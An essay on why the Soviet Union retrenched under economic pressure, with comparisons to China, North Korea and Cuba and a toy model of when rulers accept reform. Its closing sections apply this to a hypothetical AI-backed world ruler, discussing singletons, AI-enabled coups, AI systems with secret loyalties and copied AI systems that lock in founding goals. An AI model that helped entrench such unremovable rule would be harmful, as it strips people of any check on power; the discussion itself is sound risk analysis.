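Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union retreated because by the 1980s it could no longer afford its old foreign policy. In their account, Soviet growth fell, and the leaders, who judged their country against the United States alone, saw that it was losing and cut back abroad. Brooks and Wohlforth leave out every other kind of pressure, including the danger of nuclear war, so that critics can check the argument against economic evidence.

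Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1960s, and Brooks and Wohlforth find that the rate halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, according to CIA figures that probably overstate Soviet growth. Between 1893 and 1913, Britain had lagged Germany by a smaller margin, 0.8 points a year, and British politicians were worried enough to reduce commitments abroad and seek better relations with their rivals.

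The number of foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists fell by almost 11 percent between 1981 and 1985, although research took a growing share of national income. Life expectancy fell, which had never before happened in an industrialised country in peacetime. The share of young men trying to avoid military service rose from 27 percent in 1964–73 to 38 percent in 1974–78. Slow growth also did more harm than it would have in a market economy, because Soviet goods wore out quickly and factories had to produce a great deal just to replace them. An economy growing at 3 percent a year might therefore have been stagnant.

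The claim about a single yardstick explains why Soviet leaders would have minded falling behind so much. Britain before 1914 had several rivals that might check one another, but in the 1980s nearly every advanced economy was on the American side, so any share of world output the Soviet Union lost went to its opponents. The Soviet Union was also the challenger, and its leaders' promise to catch up looked hollow once the gap stopped closing. The United States had lost ground to its recovering allies in the fifteen years after 1945 without much alarm, because it remained first by a wide margin.

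Soviet leaders had one main rival but several ways of measuring themselves against it. They could take pride in having matched American nuclear forces around 1970 even as their shops fell further behind American ones. The political scientist Robert English thinks most of the leadership had cared little about the country's relative position since the late 1960s and was content to muddle through. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, reply that this may be true of some officials, but that the people who made foreign policy watched the country's standing closely.

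There is good evidence that Soviet leaders saw the decline. The Cold War historian Mark Kramer found Politburo transcripts from 1980 to 1982 "full of apprehensive comments" about Soviet power, and similar remarks from the next two years. Vadim Medvedev, who sat on the Politburo under Gorbachev, later recalled that the leadership had assumed industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and real incomes had fallen. Hindsight may have affected his memory, but the transcripts date from the time.

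The cost of the country's position abroad was also rising, and the CIA estimated that it more than doubled between 1970 and 1982. The Soviet Union shipped oil and raw materials to Eastern Europe in exchange for goods it could often have bought in better quality elsewhere, and it lent heavily to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria after the Polish crisis. These costs came on top of defence spending, which took about 15 percent of output. In 1984, at a summit of the Soviet bloc's trade organisation, the party leader Konstantin Chernenko sternly told the allies to meet their economic responsibilities.

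### How retrenchment came about

The Soviet Union did retrench, but late, and Gorbachev began by spending more. He wrote higher military spending into the plan for 1986–90, approved an escalation meant to win the Afghan war, and agreed to send more arms to friendly governments in poorer countries. He seems to have expected that his programme of "acceleration", which relied on heavy investment in machinery, would pay for this.

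The Soviet economy grew by 4.1 percent in 1986, thanks to a good harvest, but by only 1.3 percent in 1987, while the budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of GDP in 1986 to 8.8 percent in 1988. Gorbachev turned to unilateral military cuts in 1988, and that December he announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would reduce its forces by half a million men. When the Politburo discussed publishing the true cost of defence to quiet critics at home, he refused because he thought people who knew the real figure would find the cuts absurdly small.

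The timing partly supports Brooks and Wohlforth, since Gorbachev's foreign policy became bolder as the state ran shorter of money. But his failed economic programme caused much of the shortage. A more cautious leader would have faced the same slow growth but smaller deficits, and might have felt able to delay the retreat.

Gorbachev could also have responded by closing the country further and squeezing consumers to pay for new technology, as earlier Soviet leaders had done. Brooks and Wohlforth think the spread of research alliances among Western and Japanese firms had made this much harder. One study of firms in information technology and biotechnology counted an average of 6.5 new alliances a year in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87. Many of these industries also supplied armies, so isolation hurt the Soviet military more than it had in the 1950s, when a crash programme could still produce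 a hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile. This helps to explain why officers as well as reformers could accept an opening to the West, though it does not show that any of them had these alliances in mind.

### The meeting of 4 October 1986

Brooks and Wohlforth's most striking evidence is a warning Gorbachev gave a week before he met Reagan in Reykjavik. He said that a new round of the arms race would draw the Soviet Union into a contest it would lose, "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". He added that Japan and West Germany might soon add their strength to America's, and that the pressure on the Soviet economy would then be "unbelievable".

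Brooks and Wohlforth place these words in a Politburo session on 4 October, and Holloway also assigns them to the Politburo. But the Gorbachev Foundation's Russian chronicle, *Октябрь 1986 года* ("October 1986"), describes a smaller meeting of the group preparing for the summit. It lists those present as KGB head Viktor Chebrikov, arms industry secretary Lev Zaikov, General Staff chief Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a deputy foreign minister, and Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, whose notes are the source of the quotation. The full Politburo met on 8 October. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006) also lists the two meetings separately.

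The distinction matters because Gorbachev was trying to persuade the others at the meeting. He wanted to offer Reagan large concessions, and he told them that if they did not give way on particular questions, even very important ones, they would lose the main thing. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, his colleagues warned him against using the word "concessions" in the negotiations. The head of the KGB and the chief of the General Staff were more likely to accept cuts because the country could not afford an arms race than because Gorbachev disliked nuclear weapons. English himself grants that stressing economic necessity was the best way for Gorbachev to win over his opponents.

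After the summit, according to the notes in the National Security Archive, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Americans were wrong to think an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union. He may have exaggerated the danger before the summit and played it down afterwards. His budgets do not settle what he believed either, because he kept supporting higher military spending until 1988, which would be surprising if he thought the country was at its limit.

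The meeting of 4 October is still good evidence that Soviet leaders connected arms control with the economy, and that Gorbachev expected this argument to persuade the security chiefs. It also gives some support to those who stress his ideas. Savranskaya and Blanton note that he returned several times to the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. A government that only wanted to save money would have had little reason to seek this, since conventional forces cost more than nuclear ones.

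### Ideas and Gorbachev's choices

In his reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, English calls the Soviet Union history's most overextended empire and accepts that economic decline was necessary for Soviet reform, but he denies that it was enough. In his view, Gorbachev and his advisers held beliefs rooted in ideals that had developed among Soviet intellectuals over many years, and they often saw their policies as a step towards a better world rather than a retreat. Not all conservatives had accepted the need for cuts. Many obstructed arms control, and Gorbachev needed considerable political skill to overcome their opposition.

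The British political scientist Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), gives still more weight to Gorbachev himself. The general secretary of the party had enormous power to choose colleagues and set policy, and Brown thinks none of the other plausible candidates in 1985 would have used it as Gorbachev did. He has also argued that radical reform was more a cause of the Soviet crisis than a result of it. The deficit figures fit this argument well.

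Brooks and Wohlforth reply to English that they never claimed retrenchment was inevitable, only that economic pressure made it the most likely response. They argue that this pressure raised the cost of every alternative, and that conservatives who objected to particular concessions never offered a convincing general policy. They also point out that Gorbachev's two main groups of economic critics, conservatives who wanted better planning and liberals who wanted markets quickly, both wanted to cut the cost of empire even more than he did. English says other responses were possible but does not say how likely he thinks they were.

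The complaint is fair, but their own claim about what was "likely" is hard to test. Nobody can rerun 1985 with another general secretary, and such a claim is compatible with almost any outcome. The best available substitute is to look at how earlier leaders responded to a weaker version of the same pressure.

Kramer challenged Brooks and Wohlforth to explain why, if leaders from Leonid Brezhnev onwards already knew about the decline, none before Gorbachev considered his liberalising steps. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the earlier leaders had begun to retrench. Those leaders held back the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 they ruled out sending troops to save communist rule in Poland.

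Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, thinks the real turning point was the Soviet decision not to intervene in Poland. On 10 December 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Politburo that Soviet troops would stay out "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". He gave Western economic sanctions as one reason, and nobody contradicted him. The Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, wanted a promise of Soviet help before he suppressed the movement, and the Politburo took the risk of refusing.

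Three days later Jaruzelski imposed martial law, so the Soviet leaders' decision was never tested. Kramer treated Andropov's remark as an anomaly, and the Politburo might have changed its mind if the Polish communists had been about to fall. But its members were talking among themselves and had no obvious reason to bluff.

Trachtenberg also dates the economic problem earlier than Brooks and Wohlforth do. He notes that their own graphs show Soviet growth slowing from the late 1960s and falling below American growth around 1974. If Soviet leaders had known about the problem for that long, he argues, they should have become more cautious abroad well before Gorbachev, and he thinks Brezhnev's foreign policy was more moderate than most Western observers believed. But the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, which began a nine-year war, is hard to reconcile with such caution.

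The evidence makes it probable that almost any Soviet leader of the late 1980s would have retrenched to some extent. It does much less to explain how far Gorbachev went. Brooks and Wohlforth write that the Soviet leaders, Gorbachev included, would have been happy to keep Eastern Europe if its citizens had not overthrown their governments. However, they were willing to do less to keep it than earlier leaders, who had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The cost of holding the region helps to explain why Gorbachev did not use force there in 1989, but so does his reluctance to shed blood.

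### Freedom at home and the end of the state

The link between rivalry and liberalisation at home is weaker. Gorbachev relaxed censorship, and in March 1989 voters chose many members of a new national parliament in contested elections. A year later the party gave up its constitutional monopoly of power. None of these changes saved money on defence. Andropov had shown that a Soviet leader could hold back abroad while jailing dissidents at home.

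The West pressed for particular freedoms. In September 1986 Reagan agreed to the Reykjavik meeting on condition that the Soviet government release 25 dissidents, among them the physicist Yuri Orlov, and Gorbachev accepted. On 2 October Gorbachev went much further and told the Politburo that it should free political prisoners in general. The Gorbachev Foundation quotes him as saying that they were in prison for words that he, the general secretary, was now saying in public. Foreign pressure explains the first decision, but the second seems to have come more from his own agreement with some of the prisoners.

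Rivalry may have mattered indirectly. By 1987 Gorbachev believed that party officials were blocking his economic reforms, and he used a freer press and elections against them. To the extent that the economic reforms were a response to competition with the West, the political ones were too. But Gorbachev chose this method, and China's leaders pursued economic reform without a similar political opening.

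Some causes of the collapse of 1990–91, including nationalism, owed little to American power. The Baltic republics had been independent between the world wars, and from 1988 mass movements there demanded independence again. Lithuania declared it in March 1990. Mark Beissinger's *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) describes how each success encouraged activists in other republics. Russia's parliament declared sovereignty in June 1990, which gave Yeltsin, its chairman, a rival base of power to Gorbachev's in Moscow. In the Ukrainian referendum of 1 December 1991 more than 90 percent voted for independence, and the Soviet Union dissolved later that month.

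The price of oil, the Soviet Union's main source of foreign currency, also mattered. It fell by more than half in 1986, after Saudi Arabia raised its output. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms in 1992, argued in *Collapse of an Empire* (2007) that the fall cost the country about $20 billion a year and left it unable to pay for the grain it imported. Saudi Arabia had its own reasons to raise output, since it had been losing sales to producers who ignored agreed limits, but some admirers of Reagan say his administration persuaded it to do so.

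Gorbachev's reforms made the state's shortage of money worse. His campaign against alcohol cut one of its largest sources of revenue. A law in force from 1988 let factory managers raise wages more freely while the state still fixed most prices and covered losses, so people had more roubles but no more goods to buy. By 1989 the deficit had reached 11 percent of GDP and the government's domestic debt 43 percent.

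The United States, the Soviet Union's main rival, did not want it to break up. On 1 August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned the Ukrainian parliament against "suicidal nationalism". American officials worried about what would happen to thousands of nuclear warheads, and by then they found Gorbachev easier to deal with than an unknown number of successors. Rivalry had helped to bring on the Soviet retrenchment and, through it, Gorbachev's risky reforms at home, but it had little direct part in the failure of those reforms.

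### China, North Korea and Cuba

China, North Korea and Cuba also faced richer rivals, but in all three the party kept its monopoly of power long after the Soviet Union dissolved. This suggests that falling behind richer rivals does not generally make communist rulers retreat.

China comes closest to a case of outside competition successfully disciplining a communist government. Deng Xiaoping, who became its dominant leader in 1978, visited Japan and Singapore that year and the United States in early 1979, and spoke openly about how far China lagged behind. Ordinary people made the comparison too, and thousands a year were fleeing from southern China to British-ruled Hong Kong. The historian Ezra Vogel recounts in *Deng Xiaoping and the Transformation of China* (2011) that when local officials raised the problem in 1977, Deng told them the army could not solve it and that the cause was the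 gap in living standards. In 1980 the government opened a special zone for foreign investment at Shenzhen, just across the border from Hong Kong.

In China, peasants regained the use of household plots, and private and foreign firms grew alongside state firms. The government also cut its army by about a million men in the mid-1980s. Both changes are what one would expect from the argument from decline. But when demonstrators in Beijing demanded political change in 1989, troops killed hundreds of people, and possibly many more. Competition with richer countries pushed the Communist Party towards markets, but the party treated political freedom as a separate question.

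China's reform was also easier. About 70 percent of its workers farmed, against about a fifth in the Soviet Union, so letting families farm for themselves raised output quickly without closing any factories. Soviet reformers had no equally easy place to start. And from the 1970s the United States was China's partner against the Soviet Union, so Deng could cut his army without fearing that the Americans would take advantage.

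North Korea responded to capitalist competition by closing itself off. South Korea was a clear benchmark, having overtaken it economically by the 1970s and become many times richer per head by the 1990s. The North Korean government sold radios that received only state stations and punished people for watching South Korean films. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that a famine in the mid-1990s, after Soviet aid ended, killed between 600,000 and a million people. People traded in informal markets to survive, and the state tolerated this trade at some times and suppressed it at others. Its leaders put scarce resources into nuclear weapons, first tested in 2006, which made invasion much less likely but did not increase food supplies.

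Cuba lies about 150 kilometres from Florida, and many Cubans have relatives there. After 1990 Cuba lost its Soviet subsidies, and output fell by about a third within a few years. In 1993 and 1994 the government legalised the use of dollars, some self-employment and private farmers' markets. It reversed part of this when Venezuela began supplying cheap oil after 2000. The reforms therefore followed the shortage of money rather than the strength of the United States, which was as rich and as close in 2004 as in 1993. Emigration also helped the regime. About 125,000 people left by boat in 1980 and some 35,000 in 1994, many of whom might otherwise have protested at home.

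The American embargo also gave Cuba's government someone to blame for shortages, as the arms race had done for Khrushchev. Across these countries, pressure from abroad made economic change more likely when rulers could gain from that change at little risk to themselves. Such pressure did not reliably produce political freedom, and in North Korea it coincided with some of the harshest rule anywhere.

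### When change is worth the risk to a ruler

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, model why rulers block changes that would make their countries richer. In the model, a ruler can adopt or refuse a new technology or institution. Adopting it raises output, and the ruler can take some of the gain in taxes. But change also disturbs the arrangements that keep the ruler in place, which makes him easier to replace. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

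A ruler who faces strong competition tends to accept change, since he would probably lose power even if he blocked it. A ruler whose position is so secure that change cannot threaten it also tends to accept it, because he will still be in power to collect the gains. The rulers who block change are those in between, who are fairly safe unless things change. They are more likely to block it when power is worth more to them.

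Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign threat. If a backward country may be conquered, refusing change becomes dangerous too. They apply this to nineteenth-century Russia, where Tsar Nicholas I's government held back railways and factories because it feared an urban working class. After Britain and France defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56, Nicholas's successor freed the serfs and began building railways in earnest.

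The rule below is a simplified version, not Acemoglu and Robinson's own. Let V be the value a ruler places on holding power, r the risk that reform will cost him that power, e the risk that a rival will bring him down if nothing changes, and g the gain from reform. A ruler who reforms can expect g + (1 − r)V, and one who does nothing can expect (1 − e)V. Reform is therefore worthwhile if

g > (r − e)V

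Suppose V is 100 and r is 0.2. The gain that a ruler needs before he will reform then depends on the danger from abroad:

| Risk from a rival if nothing changes (e) | Gain needed before reform pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 15 |
| 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 5 |

A ruler with no dangerous rival would reject any reform worth less than 20, while one with a 15 percent chance of falling to a rival would accept any reform worth more than 5. If that chance rose above 20 percent, he would accept some reforms even at a loss. The numbers are invented to show only the direction of the effect.

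The rule assumes that reform removes the foreign danger. If some danger, d, remains afterwards, the gain needed becomes roughly (r − e + d)V. If reform makes the ruler no safer, d equals e, the two cancel out, and the rival makes no difference. A small, poor country facing a superpower may be close to this position. Its rulers might do better to lower e directly, as North Korea's did with nuclear weapons.

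A rival can also raise r. In August 1989 Otto Reinhold, a leading East German party theorist, asked in a radio interview what reason a capitalist East Germany would have to exist beside a capitalist West Germany. He was right to worry, because the citizens of a reformed East Germany could join the richer state next door, and within fourteen months they had done so. North Korea's leaders have the same problem with the South. In the example above, if such a neighbour raises r from 0.2 to 0.5 while e is 0.15, the gain needed is 35, compared with 20 for a ruler with no rival. Soviet rulers had no richer Russian-speaking state beside them, so reform must have looked safer from Moscow than from East Berlin.

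The rule also shows what the dispute over Gorbachev is about. Brooks and Wohlforth's evidence, on the cost of standing still and the savings from retrenchment, is mostly about e and g. English and Brown in effect argue that Gorbachev valued power for its own sake less than his predecessors had, or wanted things from reform that they did not. He probably also underestimated r, the risk of losing power. If he had believed it was only 0.05, he would have needed a gain of just 5 even without a rival. Nobody can observe these quantities, so a historian can fit the rule to almost any decision after the event, and the rule cannot show which side is right.

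## What an AI controller with no peer rival would no longer face

In the reform rule, g > (r − e)V, e is the risk that a foreign rival will bring down a ruler who changes nothing. An AI controller far enough ahead of every other power could safely treat this risk as zero, which no Soviet leader could do.

### World rule and dominance

An AI controller that no other power could defeat or outproduce would still have a peer rival of a kind if some small country it had left unconquered offered the controller's subjects a better life, as West Germany did for East Germans.

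An AI controller could lack a peer rival in two ways. It could have world rule, with no other states left, or dominance, where weaker states survive but cannot threaten it and it could probably absorb or ruin any of them.

In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world government would count, and so would a dictator or a single powerful AI system. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine much cleverer than people might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world.

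A ruler can also escape most survival pressure without dominating other countries, as North Korea's leaders have tried to do with nuclear weapons. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that a totalitarian group might do most to shape the long-term future by taking over one great power and entrenching itself there. Such a group would still have rivals whose citizens lived better.

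### Caplan's argument

The best-known argument that a world without rival states would be more dangerous is "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, in Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He calls governments totalitarian if they tried to remake human behaviour by terror, as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's did. He notes that ordinary dictatorships have lasted a long time without going so far.

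Caplan denies that communist governments changed course because their economies had become unworkable. He writes that they were "most stable when their performance was worst". Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler's government fell to foreign armies, while Stalin's and Mao's governments softened after the leader died and someone less committed took over.

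Caplan argues that the successors were less committed mainly because richer and freer countries existed at the same time. News of those countries leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see them first-hand, so people at the top lost faith in their own system.

A totalitarian government could keep outside contact from corrupting its future leaders by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then learn little from the rest of the world and fall behind, until foreigners could remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

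A totalitarian world government would not face the dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better, and its economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone's. Caplan thinks stagnation might even make the government safer, because officials can follow the rule "avoid all change" more easily than they can work out which changes are dangerous. He also thinks a world of a few totalitarian states could be almost as durable, since each would only have to keep up with neighbours that were also stagnant. The main threat to that arrangement would be secession, because any new country might liberalise and make the others look bad by comparison.

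Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. He calls these numbers guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his estimate depends on the existence of other countries.

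An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile called Caplan's 5 percent estimate much too high, arguing that few long-lasting regimes would last forever, but his estimate did not require them to. The newer version puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

Caplan was thinking mostly of governments merging by consent, as members of the European Union have partly done. In a footnote, he considers Bostrom's suggestion that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. He finds this highly implausible because modern communications would let rivals copy the breakthrough too soon.

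The Soviet record supports his account of disillusioned officials up to a point. Gorbachev had travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and in Canada in 1983, and Yeltsin despaired in a Houston supermarket. But seeing the West did not disillusion Khrushchev, who toured the United States in 1959 and two years later promised to overtake it. He had denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, when he had no doubt that his own system would win.

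Caplan has since put less weight on foreign comparison, at least in the Soviet case. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, he calls growing knowledge of the West a minor factor in the party's loss of confidence. He thinks Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin and the return of many former prisoners to the party mattered more. If he is right, the chapter's argument is weaker, because a new leader of a world government could also expose the old one's crimes, and its officials could lose faith without a foreign country to compare it with.

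### Orwell's four ways to fall

Caplan took much of his argument from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which three totalitarian superstates divide the world. The novel includes extracts from a forbidden book that explains how the ruling party keeps power. According to this book, a ruling group can fall in only four ways: foreigners conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form, or it loses the confidence to govern.

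In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, conquest is no longer a danger because none of the three superstates can defeat the others. Revolt is only a theoretical danger, because people without "standards of comparison" never realise that they are oppressed. The remaining dangers are ambitious people just below the top and "the growth of liberalism and scepticism" within the ruling group.

Caplan responded to these passages line by line on Econlib in 2021. He agrees that hunger alone does not bring down such governments, and he believes the Soviet Union would still exist if Gorbachev had been a confident Stalinist. He disagrees that oppressed people have no wish to rebel. He says slaves often wanted to but could seldom coordinate, and that Haiti seems to be the only country where a slave revolt succeeded for good. He also thinks Orwell overlooked power struggles inside the ruling group, which he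 expects would be enough to change the regime.

People can surely tell that they are badly treated without a foreign comparison, contrary to what Orwell thought. The strikers of Novocherkassk in 1962 knew what meat had cost the week before. Caplan's point about coordination better explains why such anger rarely threatens a government.

The forbidden book in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* also argues that war was once a "safeguard of sanity", because rulers who might lose one could not safely ignore facts. The novel's superstates are always at war but can never lose, so their rulers need only feed people enough to avoid serious trouble and keep their weapons as good as the enemy's. Beyond that, they can deny whatever they like. In a later Econlib post, Caplan calls this overstated but insightful, and compares it with North Korea, whose nuclear weapons let its leaders ignore foreign opinion about how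 they treat their people.

Each of Orwell's superstates has two enemies as strong as itself, but neither constrains it, because no superstate can win and all are equally poor. Fear of these enemies also keeps the population loyal. By the same logic, a world government would lose a source of loyalty as well as a constraint. A reader commenting on Caplan's 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter objected that a would-be despot with no foreign enemy has no excuse for emergency powers.

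The objection has some force, since Khrushchev blamed shortages on imperialists and Cuba's government blamed the American embargo. But rulers can invent enemies, as Stalin's police did when they kept files on a Polish sabotage network that had long ceased to exist. A world government could accuse separatists or terrorists just as easily.

A novel is poor evidence of what governments do. The essay *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, on the forum GreaterWrong, lists harsh governments that changed from within, including revolutionary France, where Robespierre's colleagues deposed him before the Terror had lasted a year, and the Soviet Union and China, where milder leaders followed Stalin and Mao. These cases show that harsh governments can change without being conquered, but all of them had foreign rivals, so they cannot show what would have happened without any. Orwell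 himself did not believe the regime he imagined was inevitable. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946) he wrote that a slave empire would not endure, because slavery was "no longer a stable basis for human society".

### How AI could make a regime last

Writers on AI have tried to explain why slavery, or something like it, might last this time. 80,000 Hours names three forces that have ended totalitarian governments: foreign competition, resistance at home, and the death or retirement of the leader. An AI controller might remove all three. A large technical lead would end foreign competition, automated surveillance and weapons would suppress resistance, and an AI system instructed to keep the regime going would not grow old.

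Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine the last of these in most detail in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Past rulers could not pass on their aims reliably, because heirs reinterpret instructions. Digital systems can be copied exactly, so an institution run by AI could store many copies of its founding goals, or of an AI system that understands them, compare the copies regularly and replace any that had changed. When it met a situation the founders had not foreseen, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it what to do.

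Suppose an institution keeps five copies, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted between checks. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least three copies are corrupted at once, which has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. More copies or more frequent checks reduce that chance further.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years, provided that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and enable it to defend itself. An institution with a strong enemy could not count on surviving.

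Copying protects only what the founders wrote down, so if they described their aims badly, the copies would preserve the mistake. The scheme also needs AI systems that reliably do what people tell them. A controller who doubted that AI systems would do so might prefer to keep some human officials, who can change their minds.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might seize power in the first place. Soldiers and officials have often stopped coups by refusing to take part. When hardliners tried to take over in Moscow in August 1991, troops did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would make such refusals matter much less. The paper's main concerns are AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that their makers have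 built in, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower version of the same loss. Governments have had some reason to look after people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do the work and fight the wars, that reason weakens, even if nobody stages a coup. It was never very reliable, since Stalin's government treated peasants terribly although it needed their grain, but that need was at least one reason to keep them alive.

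### What happens to each form of pressure

Soviet rulers faced three forms of external discipline. An AI controller would lose more of them under world rule than under dominance.

| Form of pressure | Soviet Union | AI controller among weaker states | AI controller ruling the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival pressure | Strong throughout | Little or none | None from abroad |
| Benchmark pressure | Strong, but leaders often changed little | Only where a smaller state does better | None from abroad |
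| Citizen comparison | Weakened by closure | Possible as long as better-off states remain | Only with the past, with promises and with the rulers themselves |

### Survival pressure and the reform rule

With e at zero, foreign danger no longer counts in favour of reform and the rule becomes g > rV, so the gain must exceed the full risk of reform multiplied by the value the ruler places on power. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on three kinds of reform, with V at 100 and, for the ruler with a rival, e at 0.15. The simplifying assumption that reform would remove the danger from abroad still applies.

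| Reform | Risk of losing power (r) | Gain needed with a rival | Gain needed with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better factory scheduling | 0.01 | −14 | 1 |
| An end to censorship | 0.2 | 5 | 20 |
| Contested elections | 0.5 | 35 | 50 |

A ruler with a dangerous rival would improve his factories even at a loss. A ruler without one would still improve them for a modest gain, because doing so hardly threatens him, but he would need a gain four times as large to end censorship. Neither would find elections attractive, which fits the history of communist governments that opened markets and kept one party in power.

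AI would also change the other terms. If a controller expected to rule ten times as long, because he lived longer or his system carried on after his death, V might rise from 100 to 1,000, and the gain needed to end censorship from 20 to 200. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them fit forever.

But r, the risk from a free press, could fall too. A controller whose weapons needed no soldiers and whose surveillance missed nothing might put it at 0.02 instead of 0.2. With V at 1,000, he would again need a gain of 20. Acemoglu and Robinson found that very secure rulers tend not to block change, and a controller whom nobody could remove might tolerate much criticism. But he could withdraw that freedom as soon as criticism began to have an effect.

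Without rivals threatening his survival, a world ruler would also have fewer reasons to be harsh. He would have no foreign war to prepare for, as Stalin did, and no arms race to pay for, though he might keep a large police force. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that world government and comprehensive surveillance could also protect people from other dangers, such as a cheap biological weapon. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his view that they would guard against "a wide spectrum of civilizational vulnerabilities" and adds that he acknowledged the risks of totalitarianism. Caplan worries that people frightened by dangers like these weapons will build a totalitarian state.

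### Whether AI could replace the benchmark

Soviet rulers learned much of what they knew about their own failures by looking at America. An AI controller might not need a rival for this, because sensors could count what was in the warehouses without asking a manager whose bonus depended on the answer, and software could detect which goods nobody wanted. Caplan observes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, which makes disasters more likely. Machines have no careers to protect, so they would not have that reason to hide problems.

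A police force with accurate information would be an improvement, and it might spare some innocent people. Part 6 of the same commentary on Orwell points out that actual totalitarian governments, unlike the one in the novel, heavily persecuted their own loyal followers. Better-informed police would have less reason to do this, although they would also find more of their real opponents.

However, accurate measurement does not show what a different system could have achieved. A Soviet inspector with perfect data on vacuum cleaners could have recorded how often they broke down, but he needed foreign ones to see that they were out of date. The controller could let one province try different rules and compare the results, much as China's government did at Shenzhen. But central governments often dislike such competition among their own regions, according to a post about the dangers of world government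 on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. If a province did well under freer rules, people elsewhere would also see that they could be better off.

Good information would help only if the controller wanted to use it. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence in 1941 that Germany was about to invade. Soviet leaders in 1967 knew how far they lagged in computers and still left central planning alone. If leaders who feared America did so little with good information, a controller with no rival to fear might do even less. He could also tell his AI systems which comparisons to make, just as Arzumanyan chose a convenient American figure for the party in 1958.

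### What people could still compare

A dominant AI controller would still face comparison with other countries. Hong Kong was tiny beside China, but it helped persuade Deng Xiaoping to change policy. A controller with such a neighbour could copy it, seal the border or take it over. Deng could not take Hong Kong without a quarrel with Britain, a worry an AI controller would not have.

People under a world government would have nowhere to emigrate, so it would never face the combination of emigration and protest that brought down East Germany's government. The Volokh Conspiracy describes emigration as a great benefit to people under bad governments and notes that countries now compete for businesses and productive workers. Caplan also values competition between governments, because it gives them a reason to treat people well enough to keep them and because trying different policies side by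 side shows which work best.

An AI controller's subjects could still compare their lives with the past. This might help the ruler if life had improved, as it had for Soviet workers who remembered 1950. If life got worse, old people would remember better times, but only until they died. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* the hero asks an old man in a pub whether life was better before the revolution and gets only scraps about top hats and beer. The ruling party also rewrites old newspapers, which AI would make much faster.

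Some memories last longer than Orwell suggested. Nearly fifty years of Soviet schools and censorship did not make people in the Baltic republics forget their lost independence. Families, churches and Baltic communities abroad kept the memory alive. Under world rule there would be no communities abroad, and it is hard to know how much families and churches could have done alone.

People could also hold the ruler to his promises, as the 1961 targets committed later Soviet leaders to welfare spending. But Khrushchev set those targets partly because he was competing with America, and a controller with no competitor could avoid making specific promises.

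Subjects would still see how their rulers lived, and might resent it as Muscovites resented the party elite's special shops. This comparison doesn't depend on a foreign rival, and the contrast would be sharper if a few people controlled most of what AI produced. The resentment would threaten a ruler only if people could organise, which automated surveillance would be meant to prevent.

Perhaps nobody would want to rebel, because AI might make everyone rich. Western television seems to have made East Germans more content, and a world with free entertainment, good medicine and no dull jobs might be very calm. The controller would also give up little by being generous if machines produced far more than anyone needed. Caplan argues that many existing dictatorships provide reasonable prosperity, so a glimpse of the outside world is "no more than mildly demoralizing" for their officials.

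Abundance is the best reason to think that life under such a controller might be tolerable. It would not satisfy people who wanted to govern themselves or practise a forbidden religion. Those who were content would depend entirely on the goodwill of the controller, or of whoever came next. If that goodwill ended, they could not strike, vote or emigrate in protest.

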